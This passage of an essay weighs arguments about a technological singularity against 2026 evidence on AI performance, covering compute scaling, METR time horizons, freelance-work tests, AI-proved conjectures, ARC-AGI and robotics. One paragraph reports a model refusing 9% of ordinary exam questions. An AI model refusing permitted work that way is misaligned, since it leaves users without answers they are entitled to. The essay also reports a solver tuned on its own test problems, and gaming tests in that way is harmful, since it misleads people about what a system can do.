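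Yampolskiy agrees that this is probably the strongest of the six arguments. His answer, that a superintelligence would by definition be better than people at AI research, assumes that someone has already built one. A speech recogniser couldn't write code, but AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, including code for training new systems. Software also has an advantage over people, which Yampolskiy mentions elsewhere in his paper, because engineers can edit and copy it. Walsh's distinction still matters, because writing code is only part of finding better ways to learn.

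The other three arguments concern limits. Walsh notes that returns may diminish, and cites the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's "complexity brake", the idea that further progress in understanding a natural system takes more and more specialised knowledge. Yampolskiy thinks it is equally possible that a system's discoveries about how to improve itself would become more valuable as it grew more capable. Neither offers data, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

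Intelligence may also have a ceiling. Walsh gives Dunbar's number as an example of a limit that emerges from a complex system. It puts a person's stable social circle at between 100 and 250 people. He sees no reason to think that people are close to the ceiling on intelligence, but little reason to think that they are far below it. Yampolskiy replies that the ceiling may be too far away to affect anything we would notice.

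Finally, Walsh argues that some problems are so hard that even exponential improvement would not be enough to solve them, and that others have no general method of solution. Yampolskiy replies, convincingly, that a superintelligence only has to be much better than people at problems that can be solved, and there are plenty of those at every level of difficulty.

### What ten times the computing power buys

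Thorstad's most concrete argument is about computing power. The best circuits had about 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence rose in proportion to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years. He finds this implausible, and asks anyone who believes it to explain what such an increase means and why it should bring extraordinary powers.

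It is reasonable to ask people who forecast machine intelligence from trends in computer chips what more hardware would achieve. One sensible answer is that 33 million times as much hardware can run 33 million copies of the same program, which multiplies the work done without making any copy more intelligent.

For evidence about performance, Thorstad relies on *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* by Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022). They gathered records of performance and computing power in two games and three practical fields, and estimated how much improvement goes with a tenfold increase in computing power.

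| Field | Measure | Gain per tenfold increase | Variation explained by computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | 242 points | 88% |
| Go | Elo rating | 246 points | 49% |
| Protein folding | Match with the real structure, from 0 to 100 | 6.7 points | 87% |
| Weather, three days ahead | Error in predicted temperature | A third of a degree Fahrenheit less | 94% |
| Oil exploration at BP | Success rate of exploratory offshore wells | 43 percentage points | 85% |

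In every field, computing power had to multiply for each equal gain in performance. The average error in three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8 degrees in 1972 to 3.0 degrees in 2017, while the weather service's computing power grew nearly a trillionfold between 1956 and 2017. The evidence is thinner for proteins, where the result is based on five systems, and for oil, where it is based on one company because Thompson and colleagues dropped three others that had too little data or data they didn't trust.

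Thorstad concludes that exponential growth in computing has led "at best to linear improvements" in tasks that involve intelligence. But this conclusion depends on how improvement is measured. A success rate or a score out of 100 can't grow exponentially for long, and a temperature error can't fall below zero. Three of the five fields use measures like these, so they could never have shown sustained exponential growth, however good the machines became.

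Elo ratings have no ceiling, but their scale is logarithmic. A lead of 400 points means the stronger player is expected to win ten points for every one the weaker player wins, counting a draw as half a point each. A gain of 242 points multiplies this ratio by about four. Chess programs gained 37.6 Elo points a year on average, so their ratio against an opponent of fixed strength grew exponentially, doubling about every three years. Walsh had raised the same problem of scale in 2016.

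Thorstad's claim that intelligence grows less than proportionally with computing power still holds after this correction, since multiplying computing power by ten multiplies the ratio by only four. But he then concludes that exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow faster than exponentially, which doesn't follow. If intelligence rose with the square root of computing power, for example, and computing power doubled every two years, intelligence would double every four years. His conclusion holds only if intelligence rises with the logarithm of computing power, and whether it does depends on the scale.

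AI can also improve through better algorithms, not only through more computing power. Thompson and colleagues cite a study which found that a modern chess algorithm could have played at Garry Kasparov's level on a single 1994 desktop processor, whereas IBM's Deep Blue needed a supercomputer to beat him a few years later. Better algorithms can therefore replace a lot of hardware, and an AI that did AI research would be looking for such algorithms.

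### How large a lead is enough

Much of this dispute depends on how intelligent a machine must be to count as a superintelligence. A machine could qualify without meeting Thorstad's standard of being hundreds of times more intelligent than a person.

Chess programs far surpassed humans through steady improvement, without an intelligence explosion. By 2021 the best program had a rating of 3547, which was 665 points above the highest human rating ever reached. A human at that peak rating could expect to score about 2% against it. The programs took about 24 years to go from beating the world champion to this level, improving at roughly the same pace as they had since the 1950s.

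This supports the leap claim more than the speed claim, since 24 years is a long time for a singularity. But the pace depends on how fast the inputs grow. Each tenfold increase in computing power adds 242 points, so a lead of 665 points takes about 560 times as much computing power. The computing power that chess programs used grew by 38% a year, and at that rate a 560-fold increase would take about 20 years. It would take less than three years at the tenfold annual growth that Genewein and colleagues estimate for AI's effective compute.

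Programs improved much faster at Go than at chess. In 2015, AlphaGo became the first program to beat a professional without a handicap. Its successor AlphaGo Zero, announced in 2017, was rated 5135, compared with 3800 for the human champion. At the average rate of progress in computer Go, 84 points a year, a lead of that size would have taken about 16 years. The two ratings may not be strictly comparable, but the gap is too large for this to matter much.

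Games are favourable cases, because a program can play millions of them against itself and learn immediately who won. Nobody knows whether skill at research responds to computing power in the same way. Still, linear growth in a rating can produce a decisive lead within a few years, so Thorstad's evidence doesn't rule one out.

In the discussion of *Summary*, one reader asked why the growth had to be "sustained". The reader suggested that a few days of explosive growth might be enough, because history becomes unpredictable once people are no longer the most intelligent agents. A defender of the paper replied that a short burst would resemble population growth between 1800 and 2000, which was impressive but hardly comparable to crossing the event horizon of a black hole. Machines might also reach superintelligence in one or two sudden jumps, but the defender thought this was harder to argue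 for and abandoned the idea of recursive self-improvement.

Thorstad makes a similar argument in an interview recorded in October 2025, Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*. He complains that people now defend a "weak singularity hypothesis", in which AI reaches the human level without accelerating growth or going orders of magnitude beyond that level. He calls this "an entirely different claim" and doesn't want people to use it to escape what earlier writers said.

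He is right about the history, and defenders who retreat to the weaker claim should admit it. But there are claims much stronger than that one that still fall short of the one he attacks. For example, millions of machines that were each several times better at research than the best people could transform science within a few years without sustained hyperbolic growth. He gives reasons to doubt that such machines would keep improving at an accelerating pace, but says much less about whether they will exist.

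In the best reply to Thorstad, the commenter who cited Roodman argues that the strongest versions of the thesis are about how much research AI can do, rather than how intelligent it is. If investment makes artificial researchers cheaper fast enough, they could more than offset the growing difficulty of research, and progress would accelerate. There would then be "orders of magnitude more effective intellectual labour from AI than from humans", even if no machine were orders of magnitude more intelligent than a person.

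People who give this reply accept that good ideas become harder to find, but deny that this settles whether intelligence would grow fast enough. In the interview, Thorstad acknowledges that people have built such models, and mentions the research group Epoch AI and people at the funder Open Philanthropy. He says he has encountered other responses more often.

He is also more cautious there than in his paper. He declines to forecast how AI will develop, and notes that sceptics have embarrassed themselves too, by saying AI would never do something it then did within six months.

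## Machine and human performance on tests, research problems and paid work

Walsh and Thorstad argue about what would happen after machines reached the human level. How close machines are to that level in late 2026 depends heavily on the kind of work. AI has proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than a century, but the best models still fail at most ordinary freelance projects.

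### Exam questions

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions from many academic subjects, with short answers that a computer can mark. When Phan and colleagues (2025) introduced it, the best model scored 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for its model Claude Fable 5.2, which could use software tools during the test.

The first score was low partly because the organisers tried candidate questions on the leading models of the time and kept those that the models mostly got wrong. Any later model with different weaknesses would have done somewhat better, so the early part of the rise exaggerates the progress, although the choice of questions can't account for a score of 74.2%.

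The exam's human standard is the specialists who wrote the questions, each in their own field. No single person could answer most of the questions, so the best models already have a wider range of expert knowledge than anyone alive, though a specialist may still beat them within one subject. Because the questions are already written and have known answers, the exam can't show whether a model would think of a good question or carry out a long project.

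Small differences between models may reflect the marking rules. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes independent tests of an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, which refused 9% of the exam's questions and still scored 53%, a record at the time. Testers can count refusals as failures or let a second model answer instead. Fable 5 ranked at or near the top when Claude Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions, but its ranking fell significantly when testers counted refusals as failures.

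### Time horizons

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. An AI's time horizon is the length of task that it completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR estimates it as follows:

1. Skilled people attempt the tasks, most of which involve software, and earn extra for speed or success. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful people's times.
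2. The AI model attempts each task several times, typically eight, and each attempt either passes or fails.
3. METR fits a curve to the results, which gives the chance of success for a task of any length.
4. The horizon is the length at which this chance is 50%.

The curve is logistic, which means it has this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and b is 1, the model has an 80% chance of succeeding on a one-hour task, 50% on a four-hour task and 20% on a sixteen-hour task. Someone who needed it to succeed four times out of five could trust it only with tasks of an hour or less. The horizon measures how long tasks take humans, not how long the model works on them.

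In METR's original study, the time horizon doubled about every seven months, from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, METR first estimated 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR didn't think the model could really do 20-hour tasks, but the interval was so wide because the test had too few long tasks to rule that out.

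In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the test from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The upper bound for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. But METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks, and the human times for the other 26 are estimates.

The choice of tasks affects a model's measured horizon as much as the model does. In a March note on sources of error, METR (2026) explained that tasks of the same length differ in topic and messiness, so the horizon depends on which kinds are common at each length. This alone often makes the estimate uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. Correcting one statistical setting in the fitting method also lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Horizons calculated from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, grew at a similar pace but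 were almost four times as long as METR's.

Opus 4.5 is now a year old, and leading models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. METR's March test contained no task longer than 30 hours. If a model passes most of the test's longest tasks, its estimated time horizon depends largely on how the fitted curve continues beyond the data, so an estimate of several days would be mostly extrapolation.

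Some of METR's human participants gave up, submitted wrong answers or ran out of time, and METR excludes these failed attempts when it measures how long a task takes people. A model that succeeds half the time on eight-hour tasks may therefore be closer to human performance than the 50% figure suggests. Checking this would require comparing the model's success rate with the human success rate on the same tasks.

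### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests the parity claim more directly because it uses work that clients paid for. AI agents receive freelance projects that a human professional has already completed, and evaluators judge whether the agent's result is at least as good as the professional's. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, when the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

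The success rate rose more than sixteenfold in about a year, while the failure rate fell by only 40%, from 97.5% to 58.7%. The rise in the success rate is a better guide to the speed of progress, but the smaller change in the failure rate is closer to what a client would notice, since most projects would still fall below a professional standard.

Whether a 41.3% success rate is useful depends on the cost of checking the work. If a client would otherwise pay a freelancer $500, trying the AI first saves about $207 on average, minus the cost of running the AI and inspecting its work. In October 2025, the average saving before those costs would have been $12.50. A client who can tell at a glance whether an animation is good enough would now save money, but one who has to hire an engineer for a day to inspect a design probably wouldn't. If a plan needed three projects to succeed and the failures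 were independent, the AI would complete all three only about 7% of the time.

The overall success rate of 41.3% doesn't show how the successes are distributed across projects. If the same 41.3% of projects succeeded on every attempt, machines would already match humans at some kinds of freelance work, whereas if every project had a 41.3% chance of success, they would match humans at none. The results probably fall between these extremes.

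The index also gives an agent full credit for matching one competent freelancer and nothing extra for doing far better, so even a score of 100% would show parity on these projects without supporting the leap claim. The index does not cover all paid intellectual work. This kind of test suits a finished project that evaluators can inspect afterwards better than a year spent managing a team.

### Open problems in mathematics and computer science

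Open research problems test whether AI can go beyond what people already know. In August 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems whose main question had gone at least a decade without progress. It had spent less than $2,000 on each. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

The number of attempts is known for a much larger release on 6 October. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved, or about 234, which is about 6% of the problems attempted. Another 27% of the 372 were solutions to special cases. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

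Only 42% of the results came with a complete certificate from Lean, a program that checks whether each step of a formal proof follows from earlier ones. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) quotes the company's warning about the rest: "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

A 6% success rate would be terrible on an exam, but it is extraordinary on a list of open problems, which leaves out everything that people have managed to solve. The list is therefore biased against people, just as Humanity's Last Exam was biased against the models of the time by leaving out questions they could answer. The result doesn't show that AI would beat mathematicians on a fresh set of problems that neither had seen, although it probably would on many of them.

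**The Riemann hypothesis.** Bernhard Riemann discovered that the irregular pattern of the prime numbers is closely connected to a function called zeta (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). In 1859, he proposed that all the zeros of this function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. If true, this would limit how far the number of primes can differ from its predicted value.

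On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct. Community members had confirmed that the code proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent programs had checked the proof. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* describes another full check, which also found no errors.

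Alpöge contributed a good deal to the proof. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his statement that he planned to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting and guided the work to the right analogous situation. Claude then "far outpaced" him near the end and chose a key quantity in the argument. Alpöge had been preparing for this problem since he was a student. The proof is strong evidence that AI can carry out mathematics beyond its human partner's expertise, but weaker evidence that it would have picked this approach alone.

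Alpöge released the proof before he had mastered all the mathematics around it, and a readable version will take longer. Rubinstein's draft of 22 November is 265 pages long and still depends on thirteen hypotheses that are proved in the Lean code but not in the draft.

The **Exponential Time Hypothesis** concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle with a row of switches and a list of rules. Each rule specifies positions for three of the switches and is satisfied if at least one of the three is in its specified position. The goal is to find a setting that satisfies every rule or to show that none exists. Trying every setting of n switches takes 2ⁿ attempts. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that no method can avoid exponential growth, so in the worst case each extra switch multiplies the time by at least some fixed factor greater than one.

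OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the exponential time hypothesis in October 2026 with algorithms whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential in the number of variables. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) states that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with "no human input", after producing 14 million tokens (fragments of text). Researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. The statement presumably doesn't cover the choice of problem, but otherwise this is the clearest case of a machine making a major discovery without help.

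People did much of the work after the discovery at OpenAI. The company asked Ryan Williams, a computer scientist at MIT, to lead the effort to understand, verify and release the result, and Williams recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi. *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (Xu, 2026) reports that Impagliazzo found the first version completely unreadable and that the team therefore produced a clearer one before publication.

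The refutation matters a great deal in theory but has no practical effect. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated how large a problem must be before OpenAI's algorithm does anything cleverer than trying every possibility. Even for the faster version, the problem must have at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses (the switches and rules), while the observable universe has only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms.

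**Linear programming.** A linear program asks for the best plan under fixed limits, such as the most profitable mix of products that a factory can make from its supplies. Computers have long solved these problems efficiently. But Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the guaranteed maximum number of arithmetic operations for known methods depended partly on how many digits the input numbers have. For a strongly polynomial algorithm, this maximum depends only on the number of variables and constraints. OpenAI released such an algorithm on 24 November.

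The same batch included a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which says that a reasonably short path along the edges connects any two corners of a many-dimensional solid with flat sides. It also included a proof of the Erdős–Rado sunflower conjecture, about patterns in collections of sets. Kalai (2026) recalls in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that he ran large online collaborations on both problems, in 2010 and in 2015–16. Neither group settled its problem.

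It is unclear how much people contributed to these results. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* that OpenAI hasn't disclosed what it asked the model to do or how much researchers steered it. The human role in the linear programming algorithm is no clearer. Even involvement that a company describes as limited can be considerable. OpenAI described "limited human supervision" in its earlier attempt at First Proof, a set of research problems, but its staff sometimes suggested retrying promising strategies, passed on comments from experts and chose the best of several attempts.

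Huiberts, in *AI-assisted Proofs Come with Additional Responsibilities*, argues that papers need a full section on how their authors used AI. A sentence crediting a model with proving three lemmas doesn't describe the method. The demand is fair, and this information also matters for forecasts, because solving a problem after one prompt is much stronger evidence that a model can work independently than solving it after weeks of expert suggestions.

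There is some evidence that these successes were not luck. Two companies refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis independently. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that they also released separate proofs of VP≠VNP on 23 November. This conjecture from the 1970s implies that the permanent, a standard quantity calculated from a square table of numbers, is much harder to compute than the determinant, another such quantity. The Riemann hypothesis matters for a different reason. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, notes that people had named it in advance as a warning sign of very capable AI, whereas a sceptic could say of earlier results that AI had happened to solve those famous problems that were easy for machines.

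### Why checkable problems favour machines

A model that rarely succeeds can still solve a problem if it can make many attempts and a program can reliably check them. If a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt, it has about a 95% chance of producing at least one correct proof in 300 attempts. The proof checker Lean can identify the correct proof, so nobody has to read the failures. But if only 1% of a model's advertising campaigns were any good, someone might have to look through hundreds of bad ones to find a good one.

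Failed attempts also cost little. Leech and colleagues roughly estimate that each of OpenAI's October results cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing. If the unsuccessful attempts cost the same, all 4,000 problems cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,700 to $17,000 per full solution. A mathematician who spent a career on 17 problems and solved one would have the same success rate at a far higher cost.

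Checks also help with training, because a developer can give a model millions of problems, mark the answers automatically and adjust the model to make successful answers more likely. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". One proof can't establish that, but the results in mathematics and on freelance projects differ as he would expect.

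Automatic checks can also help outside pure mathematics. *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* (Baek, 2026) tested language models on problems such as how much stock a shop should order. In the harder version, a model had to write an algorithm from a general description of a type of problem, without seeing any of the test cases. With one untuned prompt, the strongest model matched or beat the best existing method on almost all the cases. Specialists developed those methods, so they are a much higher standard than the work of a typical professional. But a person had already turned a messy business situation into a precise question.

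A check is useful only if it tests the right thing. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it does. Leech and colleagues wrote in October that nobody had yet checked the statements in OpenAI's collection this way, although the Lean and Mathlib communities later checked the one for the Riemann hypothesis. Scores on software tests are easier to inflate. Marcin Polkowski announced an AI-written program for solving optimisation problems and said that it already solved more of them than two established solvers. Huiberts objects that it was clearly tuned on the test problems, which invalidates the results, and parts of its code came from those two solvers.

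### Which work has reached parity

AI has surpassed humans at finding proofs for precisely stated problems. Like people, it still fails at most of the open problems it is given, but it has solved hundreds of them across many fields in a few months, which no mathematician has ever done. It can also answer a wider range of expert questions than any one person can.

AI is roughly level with skilled people on self-contained software tasks that take those people several hours. METR's estimates are too uncertain to show at what task length this stops being true, and accounting for how often people fail the longest tasks would change the comparison. The best models are at least as good as specialists at designing algorithms for well-specified operational problems.

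AI has not reached parity with humans on most freelance work. If the Remote Labor Index projects were the fixed list for testing the parity claim, and the threshold were 95%, AI's success rate would be less than half the threshold. The gap could still close quickly. The odds of success (successes divided by failures) rose about 27-fold between October 2025 and November 2026, and another rise of the same size would bring the success rate to 95%. But two measurements are weak evidence of a trend, and the projects that AI still fails may be the hardest to master.

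None of these measures tests the choice of what to work on, because examiners, clients or researchers had nearly always made that choice before the AI began. Anthropic's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis shows that a model can work out every step to a major result once it has the question. Deciding which questions deserve months of effort is also intellectual work, and nobody can judge those decisions until much later.

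## The human skills that machines still lack or perform unreliably

Choosing what to work on is hard to test, but several other human skills are easier to measure. On these, machines have an uneven skill profile, in which one AI system exceeds experts at some tasks and fails at others that people find easy. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra got a perfect score on puzzle games without being told the rules. In the same month, it failed in 39 of 100 attempts at household and industrial jobs while controlling a simulated robot.

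People also have uneven abilities, but someone who does well on one kind of mental test is usually above average on others. An employer can therefore learn something about an applicant from an exam in an unrelated subject. A machine's result on one test is a much weaker guide to its other abilities.

### Scoring general intelligence by human faculties

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tries to summarise an AI system's whole range of abilities in one score. It defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes its list of abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built from decades of results on human intelligence tests. Each of ten abilities, such as general knowledge, mathematics, working memory and visual processing, is worth ten points.

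GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27 out of 100, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, 4 out of 10 for visual processing, and 0 for storing new long-term memories.

The total depends on the choice to weight all ten abilities equally. If memory storage counted for half of the total and the other nine abilities shared the rest, GPT-5 would score about 32. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with a high total could still be crippled by one weakness, as a person with severe amnesia would be. The individual scores are therefore more useful than the total. The scale also stops at the level of an educated adult and leaves out physical skills, so it can test part of the parity claim but not the leap claim.

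GPT-5, which is now more than a year old, scored 7 out of 10 for reasoning about unfamiliar problems. Models have since become much better at this.

### Working out new rules from little experience

The AI researcher François Chollet has long argued that tests of skill measure the wrong thing. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) defined a system's intelligence as "its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", allowing for what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how hard it was to generalise from that experience. Suppose two people speak equally good French, one after three months with a textbook and the other after ten years in Paris. The first acquired the skill far more efficiently. A machine trained on much of the world's published text might be highly skilled and still be an inefficient learner.

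Each puzzle in Chollet's test, ARC-AGI, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. A second version, released in 2025, requires several steps of reasoning and takes people about five minutes per puzzle instead of 30 seconds.

The third version, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), replaces the puzzles with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and has at most seven kinds of action. The player gets no instructions and has to work out what counts as winning. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The designers avoided letters, numbers and familiar symbols so that knowledge of the world would help little.

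The score depends on how many actions the player needs. For each completed level it is

score = (actions in the human baseline / actions the AI took)²

An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and the maximum score for a game is 100%.

The foundation says people can solve all of the games, by which it means that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game finished it. A typical person would not finish them all. The baseline is roughly the median among those who completed a level, so it is higher than the average player's performance.

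The human results for the first two versions in the table come from *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), and the latest AI results are GPT-6.2's, from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Version | Human result | Earlier AI result | AI in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Two testers scored 97% and 98% | About 20% (2020 competition) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | At least two testers solved each puzzle | 24% (2025 competition) | 95.8% |
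| ARC-AGI-3 | At least two of ten testers solved each game | 0.5% (best model at release, March 2026) | 100% |

The first version of the ARC-AGI benchmark remained difficult for AI for about five years, while scores on the third rose from almost nothing to perfect in eight months. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra made the decisive jump in September. At its highest effort setting, the model needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Once a model has worked out how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected models to need far more exploration than people even when they won.

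This is parity on the foundation's measure, but Chollet's definition requires more. The score counts only experience inside the game, and Astra had already trained on far more material than a person could read in a lifetime. Some of that material may have resembled the test. The foundation suspects this happened with the test's first two versions, because Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used their numerical colour code in its reasoning although the prompt never mentioned it. The foundation deliberately made the third version's private games unlike the public ones, so memorisation is a less likely explanation for results on that version.

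Also, only the strongest models have closed the gap. An October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 but 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3. A model that is good at inferring a rule from examples evidently isn't always good at finding one by exploration.

### A missing ability or a flawed test

Low scores can mislead as badly as high ones. The best-known example is *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), an Apple paper about reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The researchers tested the models on four puzzles that they could make gradually harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

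On the easiest puzzles, ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models. Reasoning models did better on harder puzzles, but both kinds failed completely once the puzzles passed a certain size. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the solution method didn't help. Many readers concluded that the models had only been imitating reasoning.

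Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which named the model Claude Opus as a co-author. One of the Apple puzzles asks how pairs of people can cross a river in a small boat under certain restrictions. No solution exists for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three, so the Apple researchers had marked models as failing on puzzles that were impossible to solve.

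Lawsen also objected that the models didn't have room to write out the longest answers. Fifteen discs take 32,767 moves. Even at five tokens a move, the list would need about 164,000 tokens, and the limit was 64,000. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that prints the moves, several models wrote a correct one, but the program appears in many textbooks, which weakens the evidence.

Lawsen later said that the reply had started as a joke and contained mistakes. It also doesn't explain all of Apple's results. The Tower of Hanoi with ten discs takes only 1,023 moves, which fit easily within the limit, yet the models were already failing at about that size. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, 2025) repeated two of the experiments. Models solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs when given only solvable puzzles, but still had trouble with the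 Tower of Hanoi at about eight discs.

A small error rate could explain much of the remaining failure. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would complete the 1,023 moves of the ten-disc puzzle without a mistake only 36% of the time. The Apple experiment therefore found a weakness in carrying out a long procedure without slips, which is a much narrower finding than an inability to reason. A person writing out all the moves by hand would probably slip too, and the paper had no human scores for comparison.

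The same question arose over ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) argued that the official test had held back its model GPT-5.6 Sol. One setting kept the model's earlier reasoning available between moves, and the other, compaction, condensed long histories to fit the model's context window. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

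ARC Prize now reports results both with and without an adapter that preserves a model's hidden reasoning. In the standard set-up, which has no adapter, a model carries forward only the notes it writes, and GPT-6 Astra scored at most 62.7%. Astra's best score with the adapter was 99.9%. It still scored 96.7% with the adapter when its reasoning effort was set to "none", so keeping its earlier work mattered far more than the reasoning effort spent on each move. GPT-6.2's 100% on ARC-AGI-3 also depends on such an adapter.

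The standard set-up is useful for comparing companies' models under identical conditions, but the adapter seems fairer for comparing machines with people, since a human player doesn't forget every unwritten thought between moves. Better software around a model doesn't always help, though. The foundation tested a program built by researchers at Duke University with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The program raised the score on one game from 0% to 97.1% but left the score on another at 0%.

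### Learning that lasts

People get better at a job over months and years, and they keep most of what they learn. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and they normally stay fixed when people use the model. Whatever the model learns afterwards has to fit into its context window, the text it can take into account at once, or into files it saves. Continual learning would mean acquiring new skills after training and keeping them without losing old ones.

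Continuing to train a model on new material can make it forget what it learned earlier. McCloskey and Cohen (1989), in *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks*, taught a small neural network sums that involved adding one, and then sums that involved adding two. It quickly lost the first set while learning the second. Engineers can limit the damage by mixing old examples into the new training, but the model still learns in separate training sessions rather than on the job, as an employee can.

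GPT-5's zero for memory storage reflects this limitation. Hendrycks and colleagues regard long context windows as a way of hiding it, but notes have since proved a better substitute than the zero suggests. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that tries out a game in short bursts of actions. It records confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable code in files, which remain available when its context window fills up. Its weights were not trained on the test games. It used an open-source model on a single graphics processor, and its best version scored 75.56% on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard.

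GPT-6 Astra's notes were unusually compact. In one game it invented a shorthand for its position and situation: "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports scores of 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra under the standard set-up, in which a model can keep only such notes. The best model in March scored 0.5% under the same restriction.

That is very fast progress at remembering within one task. But the games take people 20 minutes or less, and Frieder's agent had nine hours for the whole test. A doctoral student keeps improving for years, partly by acquiring the unwritten know-how that Dreyfus described. A file can record that an experiment failed, but a model that reads the file each morning might not use it as well as someone who was there when the experiment failed.

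This gap matters more for the singularity thesis than most of the others. An AI researcher that started every project with only its predecessors' notes might still be very productive, because thousands of copies could share those notes. But if models could absorb the know-how from each project only through training, the pace of learning would depend partly on how often companies trained new ones.

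### Physical skill

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested general-purpose language models on ten household and industrial tasks, like putting a box on a shelf, using a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid robot. Each model practised every task five times and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It was then tested on ten new scenes per task, with different rooms and lighting. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, whereas a healthy adult would presumably succeed nearly every time. With so few attempts, the model's true success rate could plausibly be ten percentage points higher or lower.

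How well a model does depends heavily on what it controls. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested earlier models on a range of simulated and real robots. When the models moved a robot arm directly, they completed between 0% and 5.5% of kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove. No model got the humanoid robot to stand up from a collapsed position.

Speed was part of the problem. Balancing a legged robot takes about 83 corrections a second, and the models could produce fewer than one response every two seconds, so the testers paused the simulation while each model worked out its next move. The testers also let the models write control programs. The best program kept a four-legged robot balanced for nearly two seconds, about the full length of the test.

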